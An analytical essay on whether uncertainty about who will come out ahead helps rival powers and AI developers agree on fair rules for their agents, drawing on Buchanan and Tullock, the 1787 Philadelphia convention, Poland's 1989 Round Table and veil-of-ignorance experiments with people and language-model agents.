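The parties can tolerate some risk of being cheated. In a new calculation, a power that honours the deal receives 5,000 units, or 1 if the other side cheats. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, it prefers signing to racing if the chance of being cheated is below 46%. With square-root utility, the limit is 29%. A power with a 90% chance of winning will accept an even split only if the chance of being cheated is below 2.7%, even with logarithmic utility. Parties therefore need much less trust in each other if they sign while the odds are even. This is a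 stronger reason to sign early than the modest loss from waiting for news.

Moorhouse also suggests a smaller initial deal, which could cover only the resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them, and he thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But one side may be much stronger by the time of the new talks, and the terms it demands will reflect that. If both sides expect this, they may spend the intervening years racing for the better bargaining position, and the original deal may collapse.

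### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Even without bad luck, people may also regret an early deal because they misjudged it. In Moorhouse's example, the Russian government in the 1990s gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

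He proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before entering it. A deal could also contain a voiding clause, under which a future AI model trusted by both parties would cancel the deal if its terms were unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but not merely for bad judgement. A clause that covers bad judgement is harder to apply, because the losing party will want to present its regret as an error of judgement and the arbiter has to tell the two apart.

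Moorhouse thinks a cap may be more robust, such as a rule that nobody may stake more than 10% of their eventual claim. Such a cap would preserve much of the benefit for the two powers. In a new calculation, the winner hands the loser 10% of its resources, leaving the winner with 9,000 units and the loser with about 1,000. At even odds, each side values this arrangement at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race and 5,000 for an even split. A very cautious party mostly wants protection from ruin, and a tenth of the prize provides it. The winner also gives up less than under an even split, so it has less reason to break its promise.

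In the comments on the forum post, Owen Cotton-Barratt extends the idea of a voiding clause. If the parties can trust wiser people or systems to cancel a bad deal, they could agree only on general principles of exchange and let those people or systems settle the details. He suspects that truly wise deals would look quite different from those in the essay. His proposal would reduce the danger of committing to a mistake, but the parties would need to trust whoever settles the details to stay impartial once everyone knows who has won. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the announcement suggests that some kinds of agents would honour the insurance they would have bought, even without an advance agreement, though not all agents may be capable of this when it first matters.

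Other critics dispute the purpose of the deal. Moorhouse expects that sharing would leave power less concentrated and allow different systems to compete and trade. OscarD worries that two rival powers spreading into space could also threaten or fight each other. Michael Dickens, another commenter, argues that if the two governments can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have designed an agreement of this kind, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. It relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other. A halt might also keep the odds uncertain for longer, leaving more time to negotiate shares.

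### From shares of resources to rules for agents

A developer choosing a cooperation rule faces a similar gamble. In the market-share example, the equal split insured the developer against losing. In Forethought's model, the likely loser has the most reason to press for an early agreement.

Insurance is not the only gain from a common rule, however. In Forethought's model, one power gets the 10,000 units even if the two never agree, whereas agents without a common rule may fail to make a sale at all. Suppose two developers with no risk aversion can divide 100 if their agents share a rule and will get nothing otherwise. Together they gain 100 from agreeing, whoever is ahead, so news about their positions changes only which rule each prefers. Ignorance of their positions reduces conflict over the choice of rule, but they gain just as much in total if they agree after they learn who is ahead.

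Developers can also share a rule without using it up, so only the gains from each transaction need dividing. The research organisation LawAI makes the same point about AI models, which cost nothing to copy, so a leader could let a rival catch up instantly by sharing its model. Unlike fixed shares, a rule can also adapt to a developer's position, as when a second buyer raised the price of the machine part. The leader then has less reason to abandon the rule, but the weaker side gets less protection than fixed shares would give it.

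Compliance should be easier in some respects. A deal over resources is decisively tested when one power becomes able to take everything, whereas agents that trade machine parts apply their rule thousands of times, so a counterpart can respond to a breach before much is lost. This resembles the gradual growth that Moorhouse hopes to arrange between states. But a developer can change its agents' behaviour in an update, and others may not notice for some time. There are also more than two developers, and Moorhouse warns that in deals with many parties, any one of them can hold out for better terms, and coordination gets harder as their number grows.

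Some deals are useful even when the parties know their relative positions. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each own half of whatever exists, but they do not know whether each half will be 100 units or 10. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if resources turn out to be plentiful, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they are scarce. The deal raises her average from 55 to 66 units and his certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5. Two developers that know who is larger could still make a deal like this if they were unsure how much business their agents would bring in.

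Expiry dates and caps might suit rules for agents better than they suit shares of all future resources. Developers replace their systems often and could review a rule each time. They could also apply it only to small transactions at first, to see how it works before much depends on it. But such a trial, like the tournaments Torges proposes, would show them whom the rule favours.

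## Writing constitutions: the theory, Philadelphia in 1787 and Poland in 1989

The two powers in Moorhouse's model agree on shares, whereas AI developers would be agreeing on rules. Economists who study constitutions have long argued that people can agree on rules more easily than on outcomes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. A citizen voting on a particular tax knows whether she will pay it. If she is voting on how a legislature will decide all future taxes, she cannot tell how often she will be on the winning side, so she has little reason to back a rule that favours one class or region. She does best with a rule that suits someone who sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

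Buchanan and Tullock compare a person choosing a constitution to a player discussing the rules of a game before it starts. The players may disagree about which rules make a good game, but they can argue on the merits because nobody knows yet which rule will help them win.

Their main example is the number of people who must agree before a group can act. As the required number *n* rises, a member expects less harm from decisions the others take against her wishes, *C*(*n*), and this harm reaches zero when everybody must agree. But the time and effort she spends bargaining, *D*(*n*), climbs steeply near unanimity, because every member can then hold out for most of the gain. She wants the *n* that makes *C*(*n*) + *D*(*n*) smallest. For most decisions this is well short of unanimity, and there is no special reason for it to be a bare majority. For decisions that could take her property, she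 wants the rule to require nearly everybody's consent.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that everybody must agree to the constitution itself. They admit that a group needs some rule for choosing its rules, another for choosing that one, and so on. They put this regress aside, whereas Torges hopes that ignorance will stop it.

### How general and lasting rules hide people's interests

In the taxpayer example, the rule covers many taxes over many years. *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) treats a rule's generality (how many cases it covers) and its durability (how long it stays in force) as separate sources of uncertainty.

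They illustrate generality with a dairy farmer. He will almost certainly oppose a cut in the support price of milk, because it would make him poorer. But he might support a rule that ended political interference with all prices. He would lose milk support but might pay less for feed, machinery and everything else he buys, so he can't easily tell whether he would gain overall.

A general rule can leave a developer impartial even if the developer knows exactly how the rule will affect it in each trade. Suppose a rule gives sellers 60% of the gain from every trade. A developer whose agents only sell will support it. A developer whose agents buy in half of their trades gets 60% of the gain in one half and 40% in the other. That averages 50%, so this developer has no reason to prefer the rule to an equal split.

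Durability works because people's positions can change while the rule is in force. In *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a defence of Buchanan's approach, Vanberg (2021) argues that people who cannot foresee their interests in the distant future choose almost as if they had no particular interests at stake.

In the market-share example, developer A prefers an equal split only if its chance of being the larger is below 58%. The example can show how long "distant" has to be. Suppose A is the larger today, and the lead changes hands in any given year with a probability of 20%, or 40% in a faster-moving industry. A new calculation gives A's average chance of leading over the life of the rule.

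| How long the rule lasts | Lead changes hands 20% of the time | Lead changes hands 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 73% | 62% |
| 10 years | 62% | 56% |
| 20 years | 56% | 53% |

A accepts the equal split if the rule will last at least 16 years in the slower industry, or 8 in the faster one. If the lead never changes hands, A rejects the equal split however long the rule will last.

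These figures assume that A values every year equally. If each year matters 10% less to A than the year before, A still wants the market-share rule in the slower industry, even if the rule is permanent, because the early years, when it expects to lead, outweigh the later ones. A company under pressure to show results soon may therefore know whether a rule favours it when a more patient company would be uncertain.

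A mistake in a rule also does more harm the longer the rule lasts. A rule that wastes 5 units a year wastes 80 over sixteen years. The parties can limit the loss by amending the rule, but by then one of them may be benefiting from the mistake. If amendment requires everybody's consent, that party can block the change or demand something in return for agreeing.

Brennan and Buchanan expect people who are uncertain about their positions to concentrate on avoiding disaster. They imagine a rule under which a community picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every member has the same chance of being picked, so the rule favours nobody in advance. People would still reject it, because what they might suffer if somebody else is picked far outweighs what they might gain if they are. Developers who are unsure of a rule's effects have a similar reason to want it to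 be easy to change, but the rule has to last if they are to stay uncertain about their own positions.

### When people know enough to favour themselves

Buchanan and Tullock list the conditions under which a self-interested person would support a partisan rule. She must predict which issues will come up and how the generally best rule would settle some of them. She must dislike some of those results and know of another rule that would suit her better. Her gains on those issues must outweigh her losses on all the others. Finally, everybody else must agree to her rule.

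Buchanan and Tullock concede that people can often predict issues and know of a better rule. Their case depends on the last two conditions not being met. They argue that hardly anyone can foresee enough issues to be sure of a net gain, and that the rest of the group will refuse to agree to a rule made for somebody else's benefit.

That final condition is easier to meet than they suggest, because general agreement excludes a partisan clause only if no group can bargain for it. Two groups that each want a partisan clause can agree to accept each other's. A group with a good alternative to joining can also demand a favourable clause, and the others may prefer accepting it to losing the group altogether.

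Buchanan and Tullock say their theory doesn't cover societies sharply divided by class, race or religion in which one side is already clearly dominant, because that side has no economic reason to give the others an equal part in government. They add that the exception is narrow, because coalitions don't last when people can move between groups. Similarly, in the calculation above, durability didn't help A's rival unless the lead could change hands.

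In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski applied a similar idea to new democracies. He predicted that when the groups writing a constitution know that one of them is stronger, they will adopt institutions that favour it. When no group knows its own strength, they will adopt checks and balances that protect whoever turns out to be weak, and he expected these constitutions to be the most stable.

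Przeworski also considers groups that know they are evenly matched. They may fight, or they may settle on a temporary constitution, which may or may not last. This is worse than ignorance because each group knows which institutions would favour it and neither has to give way. Two AI developers with equal market shares could be in the same situation if one sold mostly to buyers and the other mostly to sellers, because each would still know which rule it wanted.

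### Philadelphia

The convention that wrote the United States Constitution met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. On 31 May, George Mason of Virginia spoke in favour of letting the people elect the lower house of Congress. According to James Madison's notes, Mason said he had often wondered why the upper classes were so indifferent to the rights of the poor, since the descendants of any family, however rich, would be scattered through the lowest classes within a few years. He concluded that even a selfish man should want a constitution that looked after the lowest classes as carefully as the highest.

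Mason's argument describes a veil of uncertainty, though he did not use the term. It depends on the constitution's durability and on social mobility. Mason knew that he was rich, but the constitution would govern people whose fortunes he could not foresee. The argument also required him to care about distant descendants, as the patient developer cares about distant years.

Delegates knew much more about the prospects of their states. Virginia and Pennsylvania had large populations and wanted seats in Congress allotted by population. Delaware was small, and its legislature had forbidden its delegates to give up its equal vote. One of them, Gunning Bedford, warned that the small states might look for foreign allies if the large ones abandoned them. On 16 July the convention adopted a compromise, with seats by population in the House of Representatives and equal votes for each state in the Senate.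 Five states voted for it and four against, and Massachusetts was divided.

The delegates made similar bargains over slavery. Southern delegates wanted enslaved people, who could not vote, to count towards their states' seats in the House, and the convention agreed to count three-fifths of them. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could immediately ban the import of slaves, so the Constitution prevented Congress from banning it before 1808.

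Mason reasoned differently about regions than about classes. In July he argued for regular censuses to adjust the seats in the House, because he expected the population of the South and West to overtake that of the North. The principle was defensible, but it would also favour Virginia if his forecast was right. He was wrong about the South, whose population fell further behind the North's in the following decades.

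Quantitative studies of the votes reach similarly mixed conclusions. Calvin Jillson and Cecil Eubanks, in *The Political Structure of Constitution Making* (1984), argue that the states were guided by ideas about good government when they debated the government's general design, but by their interests when they turned to dividing power between states and regions. Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt, in a 1986 study of particular clauses, found that the economic interests of delegates and their constituents helped to explain how individuals voted. The official record gives only the votes of whole states, so McGuire and Ohsfeldt had to reconstruct individual votes from notes and speeches, which leaves room for error.

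Przeworski's hypothesis fits the parts of the Constitution that divide power between offices better than the parts that divide it between states. The delegates could not know which party or class would control Congress or the presidency in fifty years, but they knew which states were small and which held slaves. They still agreed on those questions. A bad disagreement point could lead them to agree even when they knew whom each rule favoured, as it could for developers who would be left with nothing if talks failed.

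Enslaved people had no part in the agreement. A veil can make negotiators fair to anyone whose position they might later occupy, but the delegates did not fear that they or their children would become slaves. For the same reason, developers could overlook the interests of consumers and smaller companies that take no part in their talks.

### Are constitutions mostly a way to lock in advantages?

The economist Bryan Caplan does not think Buchanan's account describes real constitutions. He writes in Econlib's *Magna Carta Club* that a veil of ignorance may explain a few rules, but that most are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". After using the United States Constitution as evidence in a lecture, he proposed testing both theories on Magna Carta, paragraph by paragraph, because neither side had designed its theory around it.

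Philadelphia supports him on one important point. The delegates restricted amendments to the bargains in which they knew their interests best. Under Article V, which governs amendments, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and the slave-trade clause could not be amended until 1808. A rule's durability makes it harder to tell whom the rule will favour when interests are likely to change. If interests are stable, a lasting rule is more valuable to the party it favours, and that party will fight harder for it.

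Defenders can reply that Buchanan's theory is partly a standard for judging constitutions. Vanberg, following Buchanan, asks whether existing rules *could* have come from unanimous agreement. A clause that entrenches slavery fails that standard, and the theory can explain why. Vanberg accepts that people with strong beliefs about which rules favour them may not agree at all.

This only partly answers Caplan, because a standard is not a prediction of what people will do. Brennan and Buchanan's better answer is that uncertainty depends on how people design the choices they face. Unlike Rawls, they let people keep their knowledge of themselves but make it less useful by offering only rules that are general and hard to repeal.

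There are limits to what design can do. Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*, a largely sympathetic essay, argues that the veil is often too thin because people know which generation they belong to. It suggests requiring more than a simple majority in the legislature for any payment to today's recipients that burdens future generations. But pensioners can see that such a rule could reduce their pensions, and students can see that it might lower their taxes. Making the rule permanent does not help, because people stay in the same generation all their lives.

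### What each side expected in Poland

Poland is a useful test because the negotiators soon found out how a rule affected them. In February 1989 the ruling communist party, the PZPR, opened Round Table talks with the opposition around Solidarity, a trade union that the government had banned under martial law. The economy was failing, and the party needed support for painful reforms. Similar talks followed in other communist countries. Elster (1996), in *The roundtable talks and the breakdown of communism*, gives a central role to a perceived change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, which removed the credible threat of Soviet intervention. The communists could therefore no longer judge their strength by what had kept them in power before.

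The two sides agreed to reserve 65% of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, for the party and its allies. Solidarity and independents could compete for the other 35%. The two sides also agreed to create a strong presidency, which the party expected to hold, and a new, freely elected Senate of 100 members.

Jacqueline Hayden, who later interviewed many of the negotiators, writes in *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* (2006) that the party saw the Senate mainly as a talking shop for the opposition. One of the party's younger negotiators, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, offered free elections to the Senate without consulting his colleagues. The party bargained much harder over what share of votes the Sejm would need to override the Senate. It wanted three-fifths, which it and its allies were sure to have, while the opposition wanted two-thirds, which would leave the governing side about 2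 percentage points short.

For the Senate elections, most provinces formed a single district with two seats, and the two most populous had three. ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, notes that candidates needed a majority to win. Voters crossed out the names they opposed, and a second round would fill any seats left unfilled.

On 4 June, Solidarity won about 70% of the vote and the communists about 25%. After the second round, Solidarity had 99 of the 100 Senate seats and every seat it could contest in the Sejm.

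The party had also put 35 prominent people on a national list for the Sejm. They ran unopposed but still needed the approval of half the voters. Solidarity used its television time to show people how to cross out the names, and 33 of the seats remained empty. The rules provided no second round for this list. *The elections of 4 June 1989*, an account from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, records that the authorities changed the electoral law on 12 June, with Solidarity's consent, so that voters could fill those seats in the second round.

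### Uncertain or confidently wrong?

The communists had plenty of information about their support but misread it. In a January poll, about a quarter of respondents thought the party's activity served society. Roughly 30% of people approached for such surveys refused to answer, many of them probably Solidarity supporters, and others were afraid to give their real opinion. By 10 April, days after the talks ended, only 15% of those willing to state a preference said they would vote for the government side. Mieczysław Rakowski, then prime minister, recalled a May poll that gave the government side 14% and Solidarity 40%. He and his colleagues had assumed that everyone else would vote for them. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, told Hayden that they "were used to winning the election no matter what".

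The negotiators disagree about how many Senate seats they expected. Some remembered hoping for about a third. Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the party's leadership, said headquarters expected 64. The higher figure fits another belief Hayden reports, that the party would win in about 30 rural provinces, which would elect some 60 senators. Stanisław Ciosek, who designed the division of the Sejm, claimed he had always known the party might lose. Most of the interviews took place about ten years later, when a negotiator might have preferred to appear bold or far-sighted rather than mistaken.

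The communists' choice of electoral rule is better evidence of what they expected than their memories are. Suppose 100 seats are at stake and a party has the same support in every province. With 30% of the vote, it wins no seats under majority rule and about 30 under a proportional rule. With 70%, it wins all 100 under majority rule and about 70 under a proportional rule. A party that thought the two levels of support equally likely would expect an average of 50 seats under either rule, but the proportional rule would protect it from winning none. A cautious party behind a veil of uncertainty would therefore choose proportional representation. The communists proposed majority rule, which suited a party confident of winning.

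They had advice to the contrary. In March, Werblan warned Rakowski in writing that majority rule could leave them without a single senator, and recommended the proportional system Poland had used before the war. Stanisław Gebethner, an adviser in the talks, proposed 13 large districts in which seats would follow each side's share of the vote. Jerzy Wiatr suggested giving each voter only one vote in two-seat districts, which would probably have let the party take many of the second seats. The leadership rejected all three proposals. A senior official told Gebethner that the party's regional secretaries expected to win under majority rule, and that the leadership would follow their political instinct.

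Marek Kaminski's *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (1999) argues that the communist party accepted the elections because it greatly overestimated its popularity. Kaminski finds that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and seats broadly follow support, and that it would have given the communists a far better result. As Hayden summarises his account, the communists did not look harder for another electoral system because, if their estimates of public opinion had been right, several different rules would have produced similar results.

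The party seemed indifferent between electoral rules, much as Torges hopes developers will be, but this came from a firm and false belief rather than from ignorance. An observer of the talks might not have been able to tell which it was, but a developer would find out as soon as the rule took effect.

Overconfidence explains only part of the result. Hayden cites Kaminski and the political scientist David Olson for the view that a proportional system would have obliged the party to recognise Solidarity as a rival party, which it was unwilling to do. The communists also entered nearly 700 candidates for their 156 district seats in the Sejm and split their vote for the Senate, while Solidarity put forward one candidate for each seat it could win. Kaminski's calculation also depends on an estimate of how people would have voted under rules they never used.

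Solidarity did not foresee the result either. Its leaders began the campaign pessimistically, and *Solidarity Comes to Power*, from RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, describes the outcome as one that neither side had counted on. Ligarski's *Sondażowy zawrót głowy AD 1989* shows that opposition committees ran their own polls during the campaign, so the opposition was also trying to find out where it stood. It seems to have been uncertain, while most of the party's leaders were confident. Poland therefore fits neither case in Przeworski's hypothesis, which concerns groups that know their strength or groups that do not.

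The institutions were correspondingly mixed. The reserved seats and the presidency protected the communists, as Przeworski would expect from negotiators who thought they were the stronger side. The freely elected Senate was a check on them, but they conceded it because they thought it would matter little. Hayden uses the case to test another of Przeworski's claims, that reformers inside a dictatorship mean to broaden it slightly and end up with democracy through their own mistakes. She finds that the evidence supports him on most of the decisions she examines.

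In *Democracy as a contingent outcome of conflicts* (1988), Przeworski defines a dictatorship as a regime in which somebody can prevent political outcomes that would badly harm their interests. The communists believed they had kept that ability through the Sejm, but they had misjudged their allies as well as the voters. Their majority there depended on small parties that had always followed them, and in August 1989 those parties left to form a government with Solidarity.

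Both sides nevertheless kept much of the bargain. The communists did not cancel the elections, and Solidarity helped to fill the empty seats. Parliament elected Jaruzelski president in July. Ciosek told Hayden that withdrawing would have meant losing face. Solidarity's leaders feared that a total defeat would provoke hardliners in Warsaw or Moscow. Both sides kept to the agreement as far as they did because they were worried about what would happen if it collapsed, not because they thought the rules fair.

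More experience did not make such choices reliable. Kaminski's later article *Есть ли прок для партий от манипуляций с избирательной системой* (roughly, "Do parties gain from manipulating the electoral system?") follows Polish electoral law up to 1993. Majority rule had helped to end communism, but later changes to the law helped the former communists return to power. Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman's *Strategic Fools* (2005) compares electoral reforms after communism with earlier ones in Western Europe, and argues that parties facing extreme uncertainty often cannot tell which rule would win them the most seats. Parties may want to choose selfishly and fail, so a rule that hurt the parties that chose it does not show that they were trying to be fair.

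### What would keep developers' positions uncertain

Some researchers already apply Buchanan and Tullock to AI agents. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers agents that act for the owners, occupants and operators of a building and may disagree about heating or energy costs. He proposes higher-order rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and are harder to amend than ordinary rules such as tariffs. Designers would have to decide how hard each rule should be to change. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that owners or developers would agree to such rules.

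Developers would find it hardest to predict whom a cooperation rule for their agents would favour if the rule applied to both buying and selling, and to many kinds of goods. Most large developers supply agents for both sides of a trade, so they would lose in one role much of what they gained in the other. A company that makes only purchasing agents already knows which side it will be on, so it would still want a rule that favours buyers.

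The terms should also avoid anything that already distinguishes the developers. If a rule divides gains by present market share, or gives an extra vote to the company with the most users, everybody knows whom it favours when they sign. Even a neutral-sounding measure such as "credit for past development costs" can have this problem, because each company knows roughly what it has spent.

Making the rule last is less promising for AI than for a constitution. Leads may change hands quickly, which helps, but developers will be reluctant to bind their agents for 8 or 16 years without knowing what those agents will be like. They could instead delay the date the rule takes effect. In the slower industry of the earlier calculation, A is certain to lead today but has only a 56% chance of leading in four years. If the rule takes effect then, A prefers an equal split even if the rule lasts only one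 year. A's impatience no longer matters because all the years under the rule are distant.

The drawback is that agents have no common rule for four years, and the developers must resist reopening the agreement while they learn who is ahead. They could reduce the temptation to reopen it by making the rule for dividing gains hard to amend and leaving technical details, such as message formats and time limits, easy to change. They could then correct many flaws in how the rule works without bargaining over shares again. The separation would be imperfect, because a time limit on offers also favours developers with faster agents.

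## An experiment in which people chose an AI assistant's principle without knowing their place

Poland's Round Table talks happened only once, so nobody can be sure which electoral rule the party would have proposed if it had known how unpopular it was. In an experiment, researchers can make this comparison by telling some people their position and keeping it from others. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues did this for the choice of a rule for an AI system in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). The team came mainly from the AI company DeepMind, and one member, Iason Gabriel, had suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that principles for AI be chosen behind a veil of ignorance. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom.

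### Four fields and two principles

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with each member working in a separate field. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three members were people, although they were bots. The fields ranged from very sparse to very dense and were assigned at random. An AI assistant could add to the harvest in some of the fields. Participants expected a bonus that rose with every tree harvested from their own field, including those the assistant harvested.

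The researchers told each participant that they alone would choose the assistant's principle and the others would never find out who had chosen. Under one principle, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields. Under the other, it helped the players who started out worst off, much as Rawls would recommend.

People in the control group learned which field was theirs before they chose a principle, while people behind the veil learned it afterwards. Each principle helped two of the four fields, so a control participant who cared only about the bonus could simply choose the one that helped their own field. Behind the veil, a selfish participant with no aversion to risk would have chosen the largest total harvest, because it gave the highest average bonus.

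Everyone received the maximum harvest bonus of £1.50, so nobody lost money by being generous. Participants did not know this when they chose.

### What they chose

According to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), DeepMind's summary of the research, almost three-quarters of participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The summary describes the control group inconsistently. It gives that group's share as almost a quarter, but describes its bar as about half as tall as the veil group's.

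The paper compares the groups by odds ratio. If half the control group chose to help the worst-off, for example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean 72% did so behind the veil. The actual ratios do not convert directly into shares, because the analysis also accounts for which field control participants had. The last column of the table covers a second choice, which participants made after the harvest.

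| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No significant difference |
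| 5 | 235 | Labels were "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Studies 2 and 3 give the most reliable estimates. They were much larger, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

In Study 5, the veil made no significant difference to which principle participants chose. They saw bar charts of what each principle would do, but no description in words. Gabriel and McKee nevertheless write that the pattern appeared in all five studies, and Dolan (2023) repeats this in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*. Weidinger and colleagues infer from Study 5 that people may need a principle in words before they reason about it morally, but the study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. If their inference is right, developers who compare rules only by tables of payoffs may get less benefit from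 a veil than participants in the other studies did.

### After the veil lifted

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would now work against them. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had first chosen to maximise the total harvest, 29% of those who chose behind the veil kept to that principle, compared with 33% in the control group.

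Part of the difference between 66% and 30% would appear even if the veil changed nobody's attitude. Suppose 30% of people always choose to help the worst-off, while the rest follow their own interest whenever they can see it. In the control group, everybody in a sparse field chooses to help the worst-off, but only the committed 30% still do so after moving to a dense one. Behind the veil, some of the uncommitted choose the other principle from the start. If 75% of people choose to help the worst-off, the committed 30% make up 40% of that group. The veil may therefore have strengthened people's commitment, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

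In study 2, a third of the people who chose to help the worst-off without knowing their own place abandoned that principle when it stopped favouring them. They did this even though the second choice was hypothetical and they would have lost nothing by keeping to the principle. A developer in the same situation could lose revenue every day it kept to the rule.

### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. Participants explained their choice, and raters who did not know each participant's group marked the explanations that mentioned fairness, equality or equity. In study 1, the odds of such an explanation were 2.2 times as high behind the veil. One participant who did not know which field to expect explained, "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

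The researchers also considered whether participants were protecting themselves from a bad field or expressing their politics. They used questionnaires to measure attitudes to risk and political views, and calculated how well each answer predicted choices behind the veil. On a scale where 100% is perfect prediction, mentioning fairness scored 51.2% in study 1, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk, 2.5% for liberal-conservative position, and 1.0% for left-right position.

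This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. People explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that choice fair. Comments about a particular choice should also predict it better than answers to a general question about taking risks.

Studies 4 and 5 also fit the explanation poorly. In study 4, participants knew that the other players were bots, which do not benefit from fair treatment, yet the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off. In study 5, the veil made people mention fairness more often without significantly changing what they chose.

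Other research suggests that both motives matter. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others as well as themselves. Caution alone would not produce that difference. *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of such research by Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), reports that people choose differently behind a veil than when deciding for others as a planner. The two choices should match if people cared only about fairness.

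Neither motive necessarily carries over to companies. Shareholders may not mind risk, and managers may feel they have no right to be generous with other people's money. Such companies might choose the principle that gives the largest total behind the same veil. They could still agree, but consumers and smaller firms would lose the protection that most participants chose to give the worst-off.

### From one person's choice to an agreement

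Participants in these studies did not have to agree with anybody, but the results suggest how far apart four negotiators would start. If all four knew their fields and followed their own interest, they would always split two against two. If they did not know their fields, and each had a three-quarters chance of preferring to help the worst-off, all four would want the same principle 32% of the time. Their preferences would be closer together, but most groups would still have something to negotiate.

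The participants also had no shareholders or rivals, and could not find out which field they would get. A developer can test which rule suits its agents and delay signing until it has the results. It also usually owns the AI system whose principle is under discussion. Weidinger and colleagues suggest studying whether ownership changes what people choose. Gabriel and McKee add that the effects of the two principles were relatively clear, whereas real AI systems may follow many rules with complex side effects.

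People who know their position can still try to imagine that they do not. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) found in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* that such reasoning made people less biased in their own favour when considering how to allocate scarce medical resources. A mediator could ask developers to do the same, although a company that was ahead would have little reason to act on its conclusions.

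### Students who had to agree

Rawls also expected people behind the veil to agree unanimously. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested this in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, along with his prediction about which principle people would choose. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, where they repeat an experiment from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 1992 book with AI agents.

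The original participants were students in groups of five. Each student first studied four principles for distributing income and tried them out in practice rounds, where a random draw put them in one of five income classes and determined their pay. The group then discussed the principles for at least five minutes and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the chosen principle set everyone's pay, at higher stakes than in the practice rounds. If the group could not agree, a random draw decided instead.

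Deck and colleagues report that 27 of the 34 student groups agreed on a principle, and 23 of those chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only one group chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible.

The popular principle is a natural compromise because a group can adjust the guaranteed minimum. With no minimum, the group maximises the average, and with the highest possible minimum, it follows Rawls. Participants in the DeepMind studies could choose only between these two extremes. Developers might likewise find it easier to agree if they could adjust a rule, for example by dividing gains by market share but guaranteeing each side at least 30%.

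These results show that groups can usually agree behind a veil, but not that the veil helped them agree. No group knew its members' income classes, so the results don't show how often the students would have agreed if they had known them. The students also had little to gain by holding out, and they risked only a random draw if they failed to agree.

### Language models in the students' place

Deck and colleagues gave the same task to groups of language-model agents, which took turns to speak and received symbolic payoffs. In the main experiment, the agents agreed more often than the students did. The researchers then compared Chinese with American models, and varied the language of the agents' character descriptions. The table gives the number of groups that settled on each principle.

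| Principle | Students | Agents, main experiment | Chinese models | American models | Agents described in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

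With their positions hidden, groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's principle almost as often as the guaranteed minimum, while American models clearly preferred the guaranteed minimum. Agents from different developers may therefore bring different ideas of fairness to a negotiation even when a veil hides the parties' interests.

With Spanish descriptions, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English and 6 in Mandarin. The Spanish-language agents held more varied views before the discussion and kept more of that variety throughout. This suggests that much of the agreement in the other groups arose because their agents started with similar views.

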